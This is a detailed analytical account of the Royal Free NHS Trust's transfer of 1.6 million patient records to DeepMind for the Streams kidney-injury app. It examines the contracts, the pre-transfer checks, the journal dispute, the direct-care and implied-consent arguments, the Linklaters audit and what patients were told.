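The third round of testing began ten days after *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer. Hughes told the court that testing continued at intervals until December 2016. This fits the Trust's statement in November 2016 that a final round was about to start.

In these tests, a clinician looked for AKI in the usual way and compared the result with what Streams showed. Hughes estimated that the tests used data from 200 to 300 patients, all under the care of the kidney team. The other records were in the app's database throughout, but nobody opened them through Streams. By that estimate, DeepMind held more than 5,000 people's records for each patient whose data was used in the tests.

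The purpose of the tests affects whether they could count as direct care, and the Trust and Hughes described it differently. The Trust said in its letter that the tests had concentrated on "refining the design and functionality" of the app. Hughes said in 2023 that the design was already finished and that the tests were a safety check. The letter deserves more weight because the Trust wrote it within two months of the third test, with DeepMind's help and before anyone had sued. But the Trust also called the tests a required safety step in that letter, so they may have served both purposes.

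### The 2015 agreement

The first contract was an eight-page information sharing agreement between the Trust and Google UK Limited. Subir Mondal, the Trust's head of information governance, signed for the hospital. Mustafa Suleyman signed for Google UK as "cofounder and head of applied AI", according to medConfidential (2016), a medical privacy campaign group.

Sources disagree by a day about the date of the agreement, though the difference does not affect the later disputes. Powles and Hodson and medConfidential give 29 September 2015, and Williams wrote "on or about" that day. Inside Privacy gives 30 September, as did the Trust in a later letter. The project was due to end on 29 September 2017, so perhaps the parties signed on 29 September 2015 for a two-year term that began the next day.

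The agreement was for Patient Rescue, a trial platform that would provide "analytics as a service" to NHS hospitals. One part, safety alerts for acute kidney injury, became Streams. The other was "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" for a range of conditions and organs. DeepMind could therefore have started work on a tool for heart failure or sepsis under the same contract and with the same records, though DeepMind and Google say they never did.

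The agreement did set limits on how DeepMind could handle the data:

- The Trust remained the data controller, and DeepMind had to follow its instructions.
- Only staff appointed by DeepMind or Google UK could have access.
- The data could not leave the European Economic Area.
- The Trust could inspect DeepMind's premises to check compliance.
- DeepMind had to replace names with codes before using data for anything other than direct care, and research required anonymised data and ethical approval.
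- At the end of the project, DeepMind had to return identifiable data and destroy whatever remained.

The agreement did not mention machine learning. The conditions on research limited DeepMind's use of it, but the contract contained no ban to support the company's public assurances. Those assurances were also limited, since Suleyman said when DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 that the app did not use AI but that this might change.

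The agreement also did not explicitly require DeepMind to keep the records separate from Google's other data. DeepMind had publicly promised never to link them with Google accounts or products, but Powles and Hodson objected that this promise had "little to no legal foundation". ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records*, however, reported that the deal barred Google from using the data elsewhere in its business. DeepMind later pointed to a clause under which it "will only use the personal data to provide the services under this Agreement". That clause would have ruled out advertising, so Powles and Hodson overstated their objection. But it restricted medical uses only weakly, because the agreement defined the services so broadly.

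The Trust gave the National Data Guardian a misleading impression of these terms. The agreement allowed research on anonymised data and set rules for uses other than direct care. In June 2016 Caldicott wrote that she understood the contract to forbid DeepMind from using the data for research or other secondary purposes, and the Royal Free replied that she was right. The same reply told her that the partners' research goals extended beyond AKI to patients who were deteriorating for other reasons, so the Trust was not hiding its wider ambitions from her.

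The agreement also gave an odd reason for sending old records, which according to Powles and Hodson was to help evaluate and audit the AKI product. The Trust later defended the transfer by saying that doctors needed the history to treat patients, which was a better reason but not the one in the contract. After the ICO's ruling, DeepMind (2017) accepted that the agreement should have been much more detailed.

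### The checks before the transfer

The security form that NHS Digital reviewed in December 2015 was a routine requirement, a self-assessment of whether an organisation's computers are fit to hold NHS data. About 1,500 outside organisations had completed it. DeepMind scored full marks at the highest level, according to the Trust, and NHS Digital later visited the data centre and confirmed that it was secure. But the form does not cover whether a hospital should send the data, or how much it should send.

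A privacy impact assessment describes what a project will do with personal data, identifies the risks to the people concerned and considers how to reduce them. The Trust began one on 8 October 2015, after signing the agreement. A version dated 27 January 2016 was still numbered 0.1, which suggests it was a draft. By then DeepMind had held the records for at least two months and had tested the app on patients. Powles and Hodson found that the assessment ignored both the old records and the records of people who would never have the relevant blood test, the two groups of data that most needed a justification.

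DeepMind replied that it often makes sense to assess a project after signing, once the parties know what it involves. That is reasonable, and Powles and Hodson accepted that no rule fixed the timing. But an assessment made after the data have been sent can hardly change how much an organisation sends.

Each NHS trust also has a Caldicott Guardian, a senior staff member responsible for the confidentiality of patient information. According to Powles and Hodson's *Response to DeepMind* (2018), the Trust's only record of its Guardian reviewing the deal is from months after it was signed, and the review was apparently a reaction to public criticism.

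The Trust and DeepMind also did not consult any regulator beforehand. DeepMind argued that a hospital does not need a regulator's permission to hire a company to process data for direct care. This is correct, but it applies only if the project was direct care. If it was not, the Trust could have applied to the Confidentiality Advisory Group.

Powles and Hodson wrote in 2017 that DeepMind should have registered Streams as a medical device before testing it at the hospital. In May 2017 the MHRA told them that testing had not required registration. They said they found this surprising, but DeepMind was right on this point. The company did have to register the app before hospital staff could rely on it for patients. Emails released at the same time show that a DeepMind clinician argued that Streams was not a medical device, an MHRA official disagreed, and the company then promptly registered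 it.

### The memorandum of January 2016

On 28 January 2016, four weeks before announcing Streams, DeepMind signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with the Trust. The memorandum was not legally binding, and each project under it would need its own contract. The public learned of it in June through a freedom of information request.

The memorandum described a "wide-ranging collaborative relationship" in which the Trust would be an "Anchor Partner" and a main site for developing future products. The two sides would meet every quarter to set priorities. Possible projects included:

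- predicting which patients would deteriorate, die or return to hospital
- managing beds and staff tasks
- a messaging system for junior doctors
- reading the traces that monitor a baby's heartbeat during labour

The Trust hoped for "reputational gain" from working with a famous company. DeepMind wanted a place to test its products but, according to Powles and Hodson, it mainly wanted data for machine learning research.

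DeepMind objected that it had never hidden its wider aims, since Suleyman had told the *Guardian* in February 2016 that he hoped to develop alerts for sepsis and other conditions. Powles and Hodson replied that a hope for the future is different from a company's current purpose for holding patients' records. DeepMind was open about wanting to do more, but it had not told the public that the contract already allowed it to use these records for that work.

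The memorandum gave DeepMind no right to any data, so it matters mainly as evidence of what the two sides wanted. It outlasted the first contract by more than a year. In *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, King (2018) reported that the Trust's auditors had recommended ending the memorandum.

### What changed in November 2016

On 10 November 2016 the Royal Free Trust ended its agreement with Google UK by letter, ten months early. The same day it signed a services agreement and an information processing agreement with DeepMind. The National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) lists all three documents. In a letter of 25 November, *Request for Information* (2016), the Trust told Caldicott that the new terms gave "more clarity and precision" about what DeepMind was to do.

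The comparison below draws on the Trust's letters and media briefing, the High Court judgment and DeepMind's later description of the contracts.

| Subject | 2015 agreement | 2016 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Google UK Limited | DeepMind Technologies Limited |
| Duration | Two years, to September 2017 | Five years, to 2021 |
| Services | AKI alerts, and analytics for any condition | Streams, starting with AKI and adding other functions by plan |
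| Machine learning | Not mentioned | Outside the agreements, so it would need a separate contract and research approval |
| Combining data with other data | Not mentioned, though DeepMind could use the data only for the agreed services | Express restrictions on combining or disclosing data |
| Supervision | Right of inspection | A set process for information governance, and a description of each data flow |
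| Records | Up to five years of history | Broadly the same types, plus lists of dialysis patients |
| End of contract | Return the data and destroy the rest | Return or destroy the data, unless the parties extend the contract |
| Publication | Came to light through a freedom of information request | Published by DeepMind with some redactions |

The most important change turned DeepMind's promises about Google into contract terms the Trust could enforce. DeepMind also logged every access to patient data, and the Trust and the company's review panel could inspect the logs. The dialysis lists were a sensible addition to prevent false alarms.

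The new terms did not reduce the amount of data shared. In *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients*, medConfidential complained that the replacement contract covered "exactly the same data". The dialysis lists meant this was not quite true, but the Trust described the data as "broadly the same", which supports the complaint. Patients could now refuse, however. The Royal Free's *Streams Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2016) included a list of people who had objected to DeepMind having their data. This second version of the assessment is dated 17 November, a week after the new contracts.

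The project had also become more ambitious. In the Royal Free's *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership*, the partners announced plans for a system on which other developers could build, possibly including "the first artificial intelligence-enabled tools". The 2015 contract had been broader than the public account of the project, but a year later the partners announced their wider plans and had stricter rules for the data. In 2018 the auditors asked for only a minor amendment to the information processing agreement.

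### The dispute in the journal

Julia Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story in *New Scientist*, published their article in the journal *Health and Technology* in March 2017. They had submitted it four days after the Trust signed the new contracts, and it covered only July 2015 to October 2016. They argued that the Trust had sent far more data than an AKI app needed, without telling patients and without adequate legal protection.

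DeepMind first told the press that the article contained "significant factual and analytical errors". medConfidential challenged DeepMind to publish the evidence. On 15 May 2017 Dominic King and five other DeepMind staff and advisers, including Hughes, sent the journal a list of 47 objections. Thirty-seven concerned alleged factual errors or unsupported statements, and ten concerned alleged breaches of the journal's guidelines, such as the fact that only 28 of the 102 references were academic publications.

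In *Editorial DeepMind*, the editor, Kun (2018), dismissed the complaint about guidelines, saying they were not strict rules. He and the editorial board decided to print DeepMind's letter in full and let the authors answer it, but did not rule on the 37 factual points or require a correction.

Most of the 37 objections are disagreements about interpretation. For example, DeepMind called it "misleading" to say that nobody had informed the patients or asked for their consent, but its explanation was that consent was unnecessary and impractical. Both sides later accepted in court that the Trust had neither told patients nor asked for their consent. DeepMind also objected that the article relied on a contract the company had since replaced, but that contract had governed the whole first year, the period the article covered.

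DeepMind was right about MHRA registration, and also that the 2015 agreement required it to follow the Trust's instructions. Powles and Hodson had said there was no written evidence of such a limit. In their reply they argued that the clause meant little in practice, because the Trust, when asked in 2017, could not produce any instructions to DeepMind other than the agreement itself. This is a good argument about whether the Trust was in control, and it bears on whether DeepMind was really a data processor, but it does not make the original statement correct. They also conceded that they should have worded their claim that DeepMind had no expertise in health better, since it had hired doctors and other specialists.

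In its letter, DeepMind also rebutted claims that the article had not made. Powles and Hodson had complained that the contract did too little to prevent the company from misusing the records or passing them to Google, and that outsiders had no way to check. They pointed out that they had never accused DeepMind of doing either.

### How much data Streams needed

The main disagreement was about how much patient data the Trust shared. The Trust had said that AKI affects more than one in six of its inpatients, so Powles and Hodson argued that up to five-sixths of patients had no need of the app. They extended their argument to people who had left and never returned, and to people who had died.

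DeepMind answered that nobody can tell in advance who will fall ill. A healthy 25-year-old can develop AKI after appendicitis, and about a quarter of elderly people with a broken hip do. The hospital therefore has to check everyone who has the blood test. This is a good answer to the argument from one in six, though the share of people who benefited was much smaller than one in six. Hughes estimated that Streams produced about 52,000 alerts in its lifetime. Some patients had several, so probably fewer than one in thirty of the original 1.6 million ever had one. But a warning system can be useful even if most of the people it covers never need it, so the low number of alerts does not by itself show that the hospital was monitoring too many people.

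The detailed histories are harder to justify. The Trust told Caldicott that doctors often looked at older data than the formula uses. They might want to know whether a patient had had AKI four times in three years, or had once received a kidney transplant. The Trust said patients could come to avoidable harm if Streams lacked this information. Powles and Hodson did not deny that such a history was useful for a patient with an alert, but they asked why DeepMind had to hold it for everyone else.

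They proposed that DeepMind should fetch a patient's history only after the patient had the blood test for AKI. DeepMind would then never receive the records of a man who had a knee X-ray in 2013 and did not return to the hospital. If he came back in 2017 with pneumonia and had the blood test, the creatinine result would prompt Streams to request his earlier results and diagnoses. The specialist would see the same screen as under the existing arrangement.

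DeepMind said that this "would not be a clinically safe proposition", and that the hospital's kidney specialists had told it to process five years of history for all patients, including those with no creatinine result. It did not explain the danger. Streams could not raise an AKI alert without a creatinine result, so a history fetched when the result came in would arrive in time, provided the hospital's computers could supply it quickly and reliably.

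That condition may have been the real obstacle. The Trust said it could not have provided the app's functions by drawing on its existing systems, and ITPro reported Google's explanation that the hospital did not keep kidney patients' data separately. Powles and Hodson answered that if the hospital's systems could not handle such requests, "they ought to". Their proposal was a better design, but they did not show that the Trust could have built it with the systems it had in 2015.

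DeepMind's other defence was that all hospital record systems store past data in case a patient returns. It compared Streams to the software a GP practice uses to keep all its patients' notes, and warned that hospitals would otherwise have to delete their old records. The comparison fails because a GP's system holds the practice's main record, whereas Streams held a second copy. The Trust told journalists that the app would supplement its existing systems, not replace them. DeepMind could have deleted every old record from Streams, and the hospital would still have had the originals. Powles and Hodson also noted that, by DeepMind's reasoning, any company with a clinical app could ask for the records of the whole NHS.

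The Trust had options between copying everything and fetching each history on demand. It could have sent a year of creatinine results for everyone and a shorter medical history, and left out people who had died. Hughes told the court that the Trust later asked DeepMind, in 2016 or 2017, to delete all patient data from before about November 2014, which left between one and three years of history, depending on when the request was made. The Trust had told Caldicott in July 2016 that doctors needed the full history to avoid harm, but its request to delete much of it suggests that the oldest records were not essential.

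The timing of the transfer is the hardest part to defend. Even if the live app needed every record, it did not go live until February 2017. DeepMind had built it with fictitious data, and the tests on real patients used a few hundred people's records. Hughes explained that in autumn 2015 everyone expected Streams to be in use soon and that the work took longer than planned. That may be why the Trust sent the records when it did, but it does not explain why DeepMind kept all of them as the launch slipped by more than a year. Powles and Hodson asked in their reply what the data had been for during that time, if DeepMind had not used them to develop the app and had tested it with only a small sample. The Trust could have supplied the test patients' records first and the rest when the app was ready.

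## Whether testing the app counted as direct care

The Trust did not ask patients before it sent their records to DeepMind, and it maintained that it did not need to. Caldicott (2016) summarised its reasoning in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* after questioning both partners that May, and the Trust confirmed that she had understood it. The Trust argued that the project was direct care because Streams helps clinicians treat patients, and that by using the hospital, patients had given implied consent for their records to be shared for direct care.

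Everyone accepted that implied consent can cover direct care, but they disagreed about whether this project was direct care, both during the tests of 2015 and 2016 and after staff began using the app on the wards in early 2017.

### The Trust's case

In its July 2016 letter, which DeepMind helped write, the Royal Free told Caldicott that Streams was valuable because it gave clinicians timely information while they worked. The patients who benefited would change from day to day, but each would be under a clinician's care at the time. The Trust contrasted this with tools that search records for research or population trends, which staff do not use at the bedside. It conceded that some of the data would always be idle, but said this was true of any similar system and that clinicians would see only the records of patients they were treating.

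This is a fair description of a finished app in a working hospital. But the Trust also wrote in the letter that Streams "was not, and will not be relied on for patient care" until the safety checks were complete. It presumably meant this as reassurance that untested software was not guiding anyone's treatment. By the Trust's own account, then, the app had not yet played a part in anyone's care.

The Trust could have made a better argument by comparing the testing to audit. The official definition of direct care, from Caldicott's own 2013 review, includes local audit to make sure that care is safe and of high quality, and checking an app before staff depend on it looks rather like that. *Legal challenges for the implementation of advanced clinical digital decision support systems* treats purely technical work on patient data as close enough to audit for implied consent to apply, but it gives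 the Royal Free's agreement as a clear example of a use that went too far. The comparison might have covered the 200 to 300 patients whose data the tests used, but it is hard to see how it could cover the 1.6 million whose data the Trust shared.

DeepMind's review panel could not decide whether the project qualified as direct care. In July 2016 one of its members, Julian Huppert, wrote to Caldicott that the definition left "an unhelpful grey area", since the hospital was storing data on a great many people in case they returned. He suggested a third category between direct and indirect care, with stricter conditions such as logging every access and notifying patients. Caldicott replied that her latest review had received no evidence that the definition needed clarifying, and she later forwarded the exchange to the Royal Free. Within months of replying, she had to apply the definition to the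 kind of case Huppert had described.

### The National Data Guardian's answer

Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, first put her view in writing on 12 October 2016, in a letter to the Information Commissioner, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). The Trust had said that it shared the records for direct care and that the app was not in use. She reasoned that clinicians had therefore not used Streams to care for anyone, so implied consent for direct care could not be the legal basis. She proposed to suggest that the Trust consider taking the data back from DeepMind and stop the monthly updates until it needed them.

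She also raised a problem with the blood tests that GPs had ordered. The published contract did not mention these results, and the GPs, not the Trust, were the data controllers for them. The tests further weaken the case for implied consent. Someone who goes to the Royal Free for treatment might expect its doctors to share notes, but a patient whose GP only sent a blood sample to its laboratory has done much less to signal agreement.

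On 16 December, in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), Caldicott told the Trust that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will be used for it. She added that implied consent is valid only if the sharing matches what patients would reasonably expect. She and her panel did not believe that the Royal Free's sharing with DeepMind had met this condition.

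The Trust's medical director, Powis (2016), replied six days later that she had misunderstood. He said DeepMind had used identifiable data only to test Streams before deployment, as safety rules required, and not to develop it. He apologised if the Trust had not made this clear. The Trust had not made it clear, because his own July letter had said that the tests focused on refining the app's design.

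Caldicott accepted the Trust's correction that the work was testing rather than development, but her conclusion did not change. ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes her further letter of 20 February 2017, in which she wrote that, given the Trust's clarification, the purpose of the transfer was to test the app and "not for the provision of direct care". Staff could not yet rely on Streams, so any contribution it made to a patient's treatment during the tests was "limited and secondary", a phrase that medConfidential also published.

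The letter became public in May 2017, when Sky News obtained it. In Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017), DeepMind said that safety testing was essential across the NHS and that the company should have done more to engage with patients. The Trust defended the tests in Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app*, saying that hospitals routinely use real patient data to check new systems and that no responsible hospital would deploy a system it had not thoroughly tested.

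Caldicott had accepted in the February letter that careful safety testing was important. But a hospital may have a good reason to use records and still lack a legal basis for doing so. The Trust could have asked the few hundred patients in the tests for explicit consent, or applied for section 251 approval to use the records without it. Its best excuse is that nobody had told hospitals how the rules applied to software under test. Caldicott agreed in February 2017 that more guidance would be useful, and the Information Commissioner, Denham (2018), wrote in *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London NHS Hospital* that she knew of none on the subject. Her office had by then rejected the direct care argument, as Inside Privacy reported.

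### Patients whom nobody was monitoring

Caldicott objected to the timing, so her objection no longer applied once the app went live. Powles and Hodson's objection would have applied even to a fully tested app. They accepted that patients receive direct care when they have the blood test and clinicians then monitor them for AKI. But they argued that holding everyone else's records in case they might be useful was a way of running a service for a whole population. The NHS classes that as indirect care, which requires explicit consent or section 251 approval. They also doubted that section 251 was a natural fit, because none of its intended uses obviously includes formatting an entire hospital's records for the sake of a minority of patients.

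They said the Trust was claiming that DeepMind had a direct care relationship with every patient. DeepMind replied that what matters is the clinician's relationship with the patient, not the supplier's. The Trust's doctors provided the care, and DeepMind processed the data on their behalf. Nobody expects the company that maintains a hospital's X-ray archive to treat patients either.

DeepMind was right about this if it really was a processor, as the ICO accepted, but the difficulty remains. Neither DeepMind nor, in any ordinary sense, the Trust's kidney specialists had a care relationship with a patient who had come in for a knee X-ray in 2013 and never returned. Direct care has to be for "an identified individual", and the Trust could identify which patients would benefit from Streams only when they came back to hospital.

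### The Linklaters audit

After its July 2017 ruling, the ICO had the Trust commission an outside audit of its use of Streams. The Trust chose the London law firm Linklaters and released the report in 2018. In its own summary, *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018), the firm concluded that the Trust's use of the app was lawful and complied with data protection law, though there was room for improvement. Royal Free London welcomed this as confirmation that "we are getting it right".

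The conclusion applied to the app as the Trust was then using it. medConfidential pointed out that Linklaters had excluded events before its appointment from its review and had not said whether the Trust was justified in collecting 1.6 million records. The audit therefore did not clear the 2015 transfer. However, Linklaters argued in its discussion of confidentiality that testing could be lawful.

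Linklaters argued in part that testing is a form of care. In a passage Caldicott quoted in her response, the firm wrote that the Trust tested and operated the app "for the sole purpose of eventually using Streams to provide care". But a trial of a new drug also aims to provide care eventually, as does most medical research. If that aim were enough, little would remain of the distinction between direct care and everything else.

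Linklaters' more original argument, which *Private by default* (Mourby, 2025) explains, made implied consent much less important. The duty of confidentiality could come from several branches of the law. One is equity, judge-made rules that restrain people from acting against good conscience. Another is the newer civil wrong of misuse of private information, which protects a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. Linklaters accepted that a clinician might owe both kinds of duty, but argued that equity should take precedence where a professional relationship already exists, as between doctor and patient.

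On that view, a hospital breaches confidence only if the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. If such a professional would see nothing wrong with a hospital giving a supplier patients' records, under strict controls, to make sure that a safety app displays the right blood results, the hospital has not breached confidence, even if the patients knew nothing about it.

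The test comes from *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*, a Court of Appeal case about a company that wanted to buy anonymised prescription data from pharmacists. The court held that selling the data would not trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience and so would not breach confidence. Linklaters relied heavily on the decision, although the records the Trust sent to DeepMind identified patients.

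Linklaters also considered the question from the patient's perspective, arguing that patients would reasonably expect a hospital to test a system properly before using it. It suggested that "the reasonable patient on the Clapham omnibus", a version of the English courts' old image of an ordinary person, might well answer with a testy "Oh, of course!" if asked.

### The clinician's conscience and the patient's expectations

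On 9 August 2018, Denham asked Caldicott for her view of the audit. Caldicott replied twelve days later, stating her "fundamental disagreement" with the idea that the clinician's point of view decides whether there has been a breach (National Data Guardian, 2018). She acknowledged that only the courts can rule on the common law, and argued that they had moved away from the conscience test.

She gave two reasons for doubting that Linklaters could rely so heavily on *Source Informatics*. The case was about anonymised data, and the court decided it before the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force. That Act let people in the United Kingdom enforce in the domestic courts their right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2002 the senior judge Lord Woolf described the older case law on confidence as "largely of historic interest only".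 In a 2004 case about a newspaper's report that the model Naomi Campbell was being treated for drug addiction, Lord Hope said that a court should put itself in the position of a reasonable person who needs that treatment.

The court in *Primary Group UK Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2014) also doubted *Source Informatics*, according to the published summary of the case. *Primary Group* was a commercial dispute over a bank's handling of confidential reports, so it did not settle what doctors owe their patients. But it suggests that *Source Informatics* was a risky precedent to rely on in an argument about 1.6 million medical records.

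Caldicott rejected most of Linklaters' other arguments as well:

- On direct care, she repeated that using 1.6 million identifiable records for safety testing did not qualify. The testing stage, in her view, needed a legal basis of its own, separate from that for live use.
- Linklaters had argued that there is no breach of confidence without some detriment to the patient. She answered that interference with a reasonable expectation of privacy is enough, and cited several cases in support, including *Source Informatics* itself.
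- Linklaters had described DeepMind as the Trust's "confidential agent". She doubted that another concept was necessary or helpful.

She also had reasons beyond the law. Doctors already had professional guidance to consider how patients would expect them to use information, and she had long argued that patients should face "no surprises" about who had seen their records. She thought a test based on clinicians' consciences would take the NHS back towards a time when doctors made these decisions for their patients.

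Taylor and Wilson (2019) developed the legal argument in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*, published in the *Medical Law Review*. They began with the advice that doctors may share identifiable records only with the patient's consent, under a statute or in an overriding public interest, which they called the standard account. For direct care, this account depends on implied consent, which they thought hospitals had stretched too far. A patient who agrees to see a specialist does give implied consent, because they know, at least roughly, that the GP will pass on the relevant notes. If a patient does not know that their records are being shared, the hospital is only presuming that they would have agreed.

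They traced the problem partly to Caldicott's 2013 review, which separated direct from indirect care. This unintentionally led some institutions to think that they automatically had consent for any activity they labelled direct care. They gave the Royal Free as the leading example. They proposed that institutions stop claiming consent where none exists and ask instead whether a use fits the patient's reasonable expectations. If it does, the hospital could lawfully share the information.

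In her letters, Caldicott treated reasonable expectations as a condition that implied consent must meet. Taylor and Wilson went further and proposed them as an alternative to consent, an idea that she told Denham her panel was still considering. When she published her correspondence with the ICO on 23 August 2019, she nevertheless wrote in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that their article was "very convincing" and that reasonable expectations were the touchstone of the duty of confidence. Taylor and Wilson were members of her advisory panel, as she noted, so the article is a fuller statement of a view that her panel had helped to shape and is not independent support for it.

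The article also revived the argument over why the Trust had shared the records. It originally gave the purpose as "development and testing" of the app. In a correction, Taylor and Wilson (2020) replaced this with what the Trust "maintained to be clinical safety testing", to reflect the Trust's position that testing had been the only purpose. They did not change their criticism of the consent argument.

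Not everyone thinks that the newer test has replaced the older one. Mourby reports that another legal scholar, Dove, still sees equity as the proper foundation of medical confidentiality, though he finds the law ambiguous and unsatisfactory. Mourby sides with Taylor and Wilson against the conscience test, arguing that a right to privacy would be worth little if it disappeared whenever the person infringing it had a clear conscience. But she is also sceptical of the reasonable expectations test, and the Streams case shows why, since Caldicott and Linklaters both asked what a reasonable patient would expect and reached opposite conclusions.

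They did so by asking different questions. Most patients probably expect a hospital to test its computers, but far fewer would expect it to send a technology company the record of an abortion or an HIV diagnosis to test an app for kidney injury. Caldicott's question is fairer to the facts because it specifies which information went to whom. But the test has no rule for how much detail a judge should include. Asking real patients would not settle the matter in court either. Mourby quotes Lord Reed's remark that the reasonable person is a legal standard for the court to apply, so evidence of what actual people expect would be irrelevant.

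The test can also reduce protection. In *R (W, X, Y and Z) v Secretary of State for Health* (2015), which Taylor and Wilson rely on, the Court of Appeal considered overseas patients who owed the NHS more than £1,000. Hospitals had told such patients that their details might go to the Home Office. The court held that they could not reasonably expect the hospitals to withhold those details from the Home Office, so the information was generally not private in relation to it. Mourby thinks the decision was wrong. She proposes that courts should presume an expectation of privacy whenever anyone uses identifiable records for something other than the patient's care, unless the other side produces evidence against it.

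This weakness hardly matters for the app tests of 2015 and 2016, because the Trust had told patients nothing that could have changed their expectations. It matters more for hospitals that do give notice, because if a leaflet can change what patients reasonably expect, a hospital might satisfy the reasonable-expectations test by announcing its plans, however much data it intends to share.

### Doubts about live use

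When Caldicott's letter leaked in May 2017, the Trust stressed that the testing was over and that she had not raised any issue with how Streams was then operating. This was true, and the Trust's position had improved because clinicians now relied on the app and patients could object to the use of their data. But medConfidential (2017) complained that DeepMind still received a regular file on every patient, whether or not Streams had anything to do with their care. Powles and Hodson had made the same objection, and the ICO soon asked about it too.

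The National Data Guardian (2019) later released the emails in response to a freedom of information request. On 20 October 2017 Victoria Cetinkaya, a senior policy officer at the ICO, wrote to Caldicott's office about the legal basis for live use. She had read the panel's published account of implied consent. It required that the sharing inform decisions about an individual's care, and that the patient understand it and seem content with it. She wondered whether the word "individual" was a problem. Streams held more than a million records, but it would inform care decisions only for patients who came back to hospital and had a blood test, and most would not. She asked whether implied consent could be understood "on a more general level".

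Caldicott's office gave her informal guidance by telephone ten days later, so the emails do not contain an answer. Caldicott returned to the question in her letter of August 2018. She wrote that live use raised questions of proportionality, because the Trust was using so much information about so many people for a system that would benefit relatively few of them. She did not claim that live use fell outside direct care. She suggested a comparison with "risk stratification for case finding".

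Risk stratification means sorting people by their risk of a bad outcome. Software might examine the records of everyone registered with local GPs and score each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission. In case finding, the GP then contacts the patients with the highest scores and offers them help. Health authorities also use the scores to predict demand and plan services, which is not direct care. Streams resembles case finding in that it holds many people's data to find the few who need attention.

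In February 2019 Cetinkaya asked whether an organisation must still assess proportionality if case finding is direct care, and whether it must leave out patients with a minimal chance of selection. Jenny Westaway of the National Data Guardian's office consulted a doctor on the advisory panel and replied on 21 February. According to the emails, the office would expect an organisation to assess both the necessity and the proportionality of the processing, including whether it was practicable to exclude such patients.

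On this approach, a search through many people's records can be direct care even if it helps only a few, which Powles and Hodson had denied. But calling the search direct care does not entitle a hospital to everyone's data, so the Trust would have had to explain why it could not leave out, for example, people who had died.

The comparison also partly counts against the Trust. Westaway explained that organisations carried out risk stratification with section 251 approval and used the NHS number as the only patient identifier, whereas Streams relied on implied consent and used names and addresses. The difference matters less than it seems to, because the risk stratification processing also served planning, which would have needed approval anyway, and because a doctor who receives an urgent alert has to know which patient it is about. Still, the closest parallel that Caldicott's office could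 find had a statutory safeguard that Streams lacked.

According to medConfidential, Linklaters also justified holding everyone's data by relying on patients' "vital interests", a ground in data protection law that covers threats to life, and argued that the threat might lie in the future or never materialise. medConfidential objected that these were the interests of a hypothetical patient, not of the actual people in the database. It also found a more practical explanation in the audit, which was that the Trust's computers could not yet supply records live on request. Linklaters described this limitation as temporary. If so, the case for keeping a full copy in Streams should have weakened as the Trust modernised its systems. The ICO closed its file in July 2019 and reported no outstanding concerns about how the Trust was then using the data.

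### What no court has decided

Caldicott and Linklaters did agree that there is very little case law on the limits of implied consent. The NHS has relied on implied consent for decades, and Caldicott wrote that nobody had challenged it in the courts. No judge has decided whether testing software on patients' records can be direct care. Caldicott was an adviser with no power to rule on the law, and no tribunal reviewed the ICO's findings because the Trust accepted them.

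The damages claim left this unresolved. Prismall sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information but did not sue the Trust, so, as Mourby observes, the court had no opportunity to decide how a hospital's equitable duty of confidence relates to the newer protection for private information. The weight of recent authority favours Caldicott's approach over Linklaters', but no court has chosen between them in a case about a hospital and its supplier. The courts also have not answered Cetinkaya's question of whether implied consent can cover a million people whose care the app will never affect.

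## What patients were told and what the Information Commissioner found

No court ruled on the Trust's claim that it had patients' implied consent, but the Information Commissioner decided whether the Trust had complied with the Data Protection Act 1998. Several of her findings followed from patients not knowing that DeepMind had their records.

### What a patient could have found out

The Trust's website had a notice about its use of information, which Caldicott summarised in June 2016. It said that the Trust shared information with other organisations, including some outside the NHS, to provide care. It did not name DeepMind or any particular project. The notice was probably no more specific in November 2015, so a former patient who checked it then would probably not have learned who held her hospital records. The Royal Free also told Caldicott that a summary of the application for ethics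 approval was publicly available, but that application was for the machine-learning study, which DeepMind says it never carried out, and not for the app.

On 24 February 2016, DeepMind announced that it was working with the Trust on an app for kidney injury. Powles and Hodson point out that DeepMind did not mention how much data it held or what kind. A patient who had been to the hospital with a broken arm would have had no reason to think the news concerned her.

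Patients could have learned the extent of the data sharing on 29 April 2016, when Hodson, who had obtained the 2015 agreement, published his report in *New Scientist*. *Google AI Has Access to Large Amounts of Patient Data* (Price, 2016) repeated his main point the same day, that the collaboration went far beyond what DeepMind had announced. The agreement covered five years of blood tests, admissions to accident and emergency, and diagnoses unrelated to the kidneys. When the report appeared, the contract was seven months old and DeepMind had held the records for at least five months.

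In its first official reply, Google, which handled the press for DeepMind at the time, said that it would not use the full scope of the agreement and was only building a kidney app. The Trust at first stated that DeepMind would not receive any data that identified patients. This was wrong, and the Trust corrected it, but according to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, the mistake had already set off an irrelevant argument about encryption and anonymisation.

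In May 2016 the Trust publicised an opt-out for patients who did not want DeepMind to have their data. Two of the three rounds of testing that it later listed for Caldicott had already ended, and the third began on 9 May. Powles and Hodson called the opt-out "poor compensation" because the Trust drew attention to it only after the press had exposed the arrangement. On 1 July the Trust was still "looking into the best way" to mention DeepMind in its website's privacy statement.

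DeepMind held its first meeting for patients and the public on 20 September. By 25 November the Royal Free had put up posters in the busiest parts of its hospitals, designed banners for the main receptions and expanded the questions and answers on its website. It had also produced leaflets to hand out across its sites and was planning an animated film. This was an improvement, but the posters would have missed former patients who never returned and people whose only contact with the Trust was a blood sample their GP had sent to its laboratory. The Trust had the weakest case for sharing these two groups' records.

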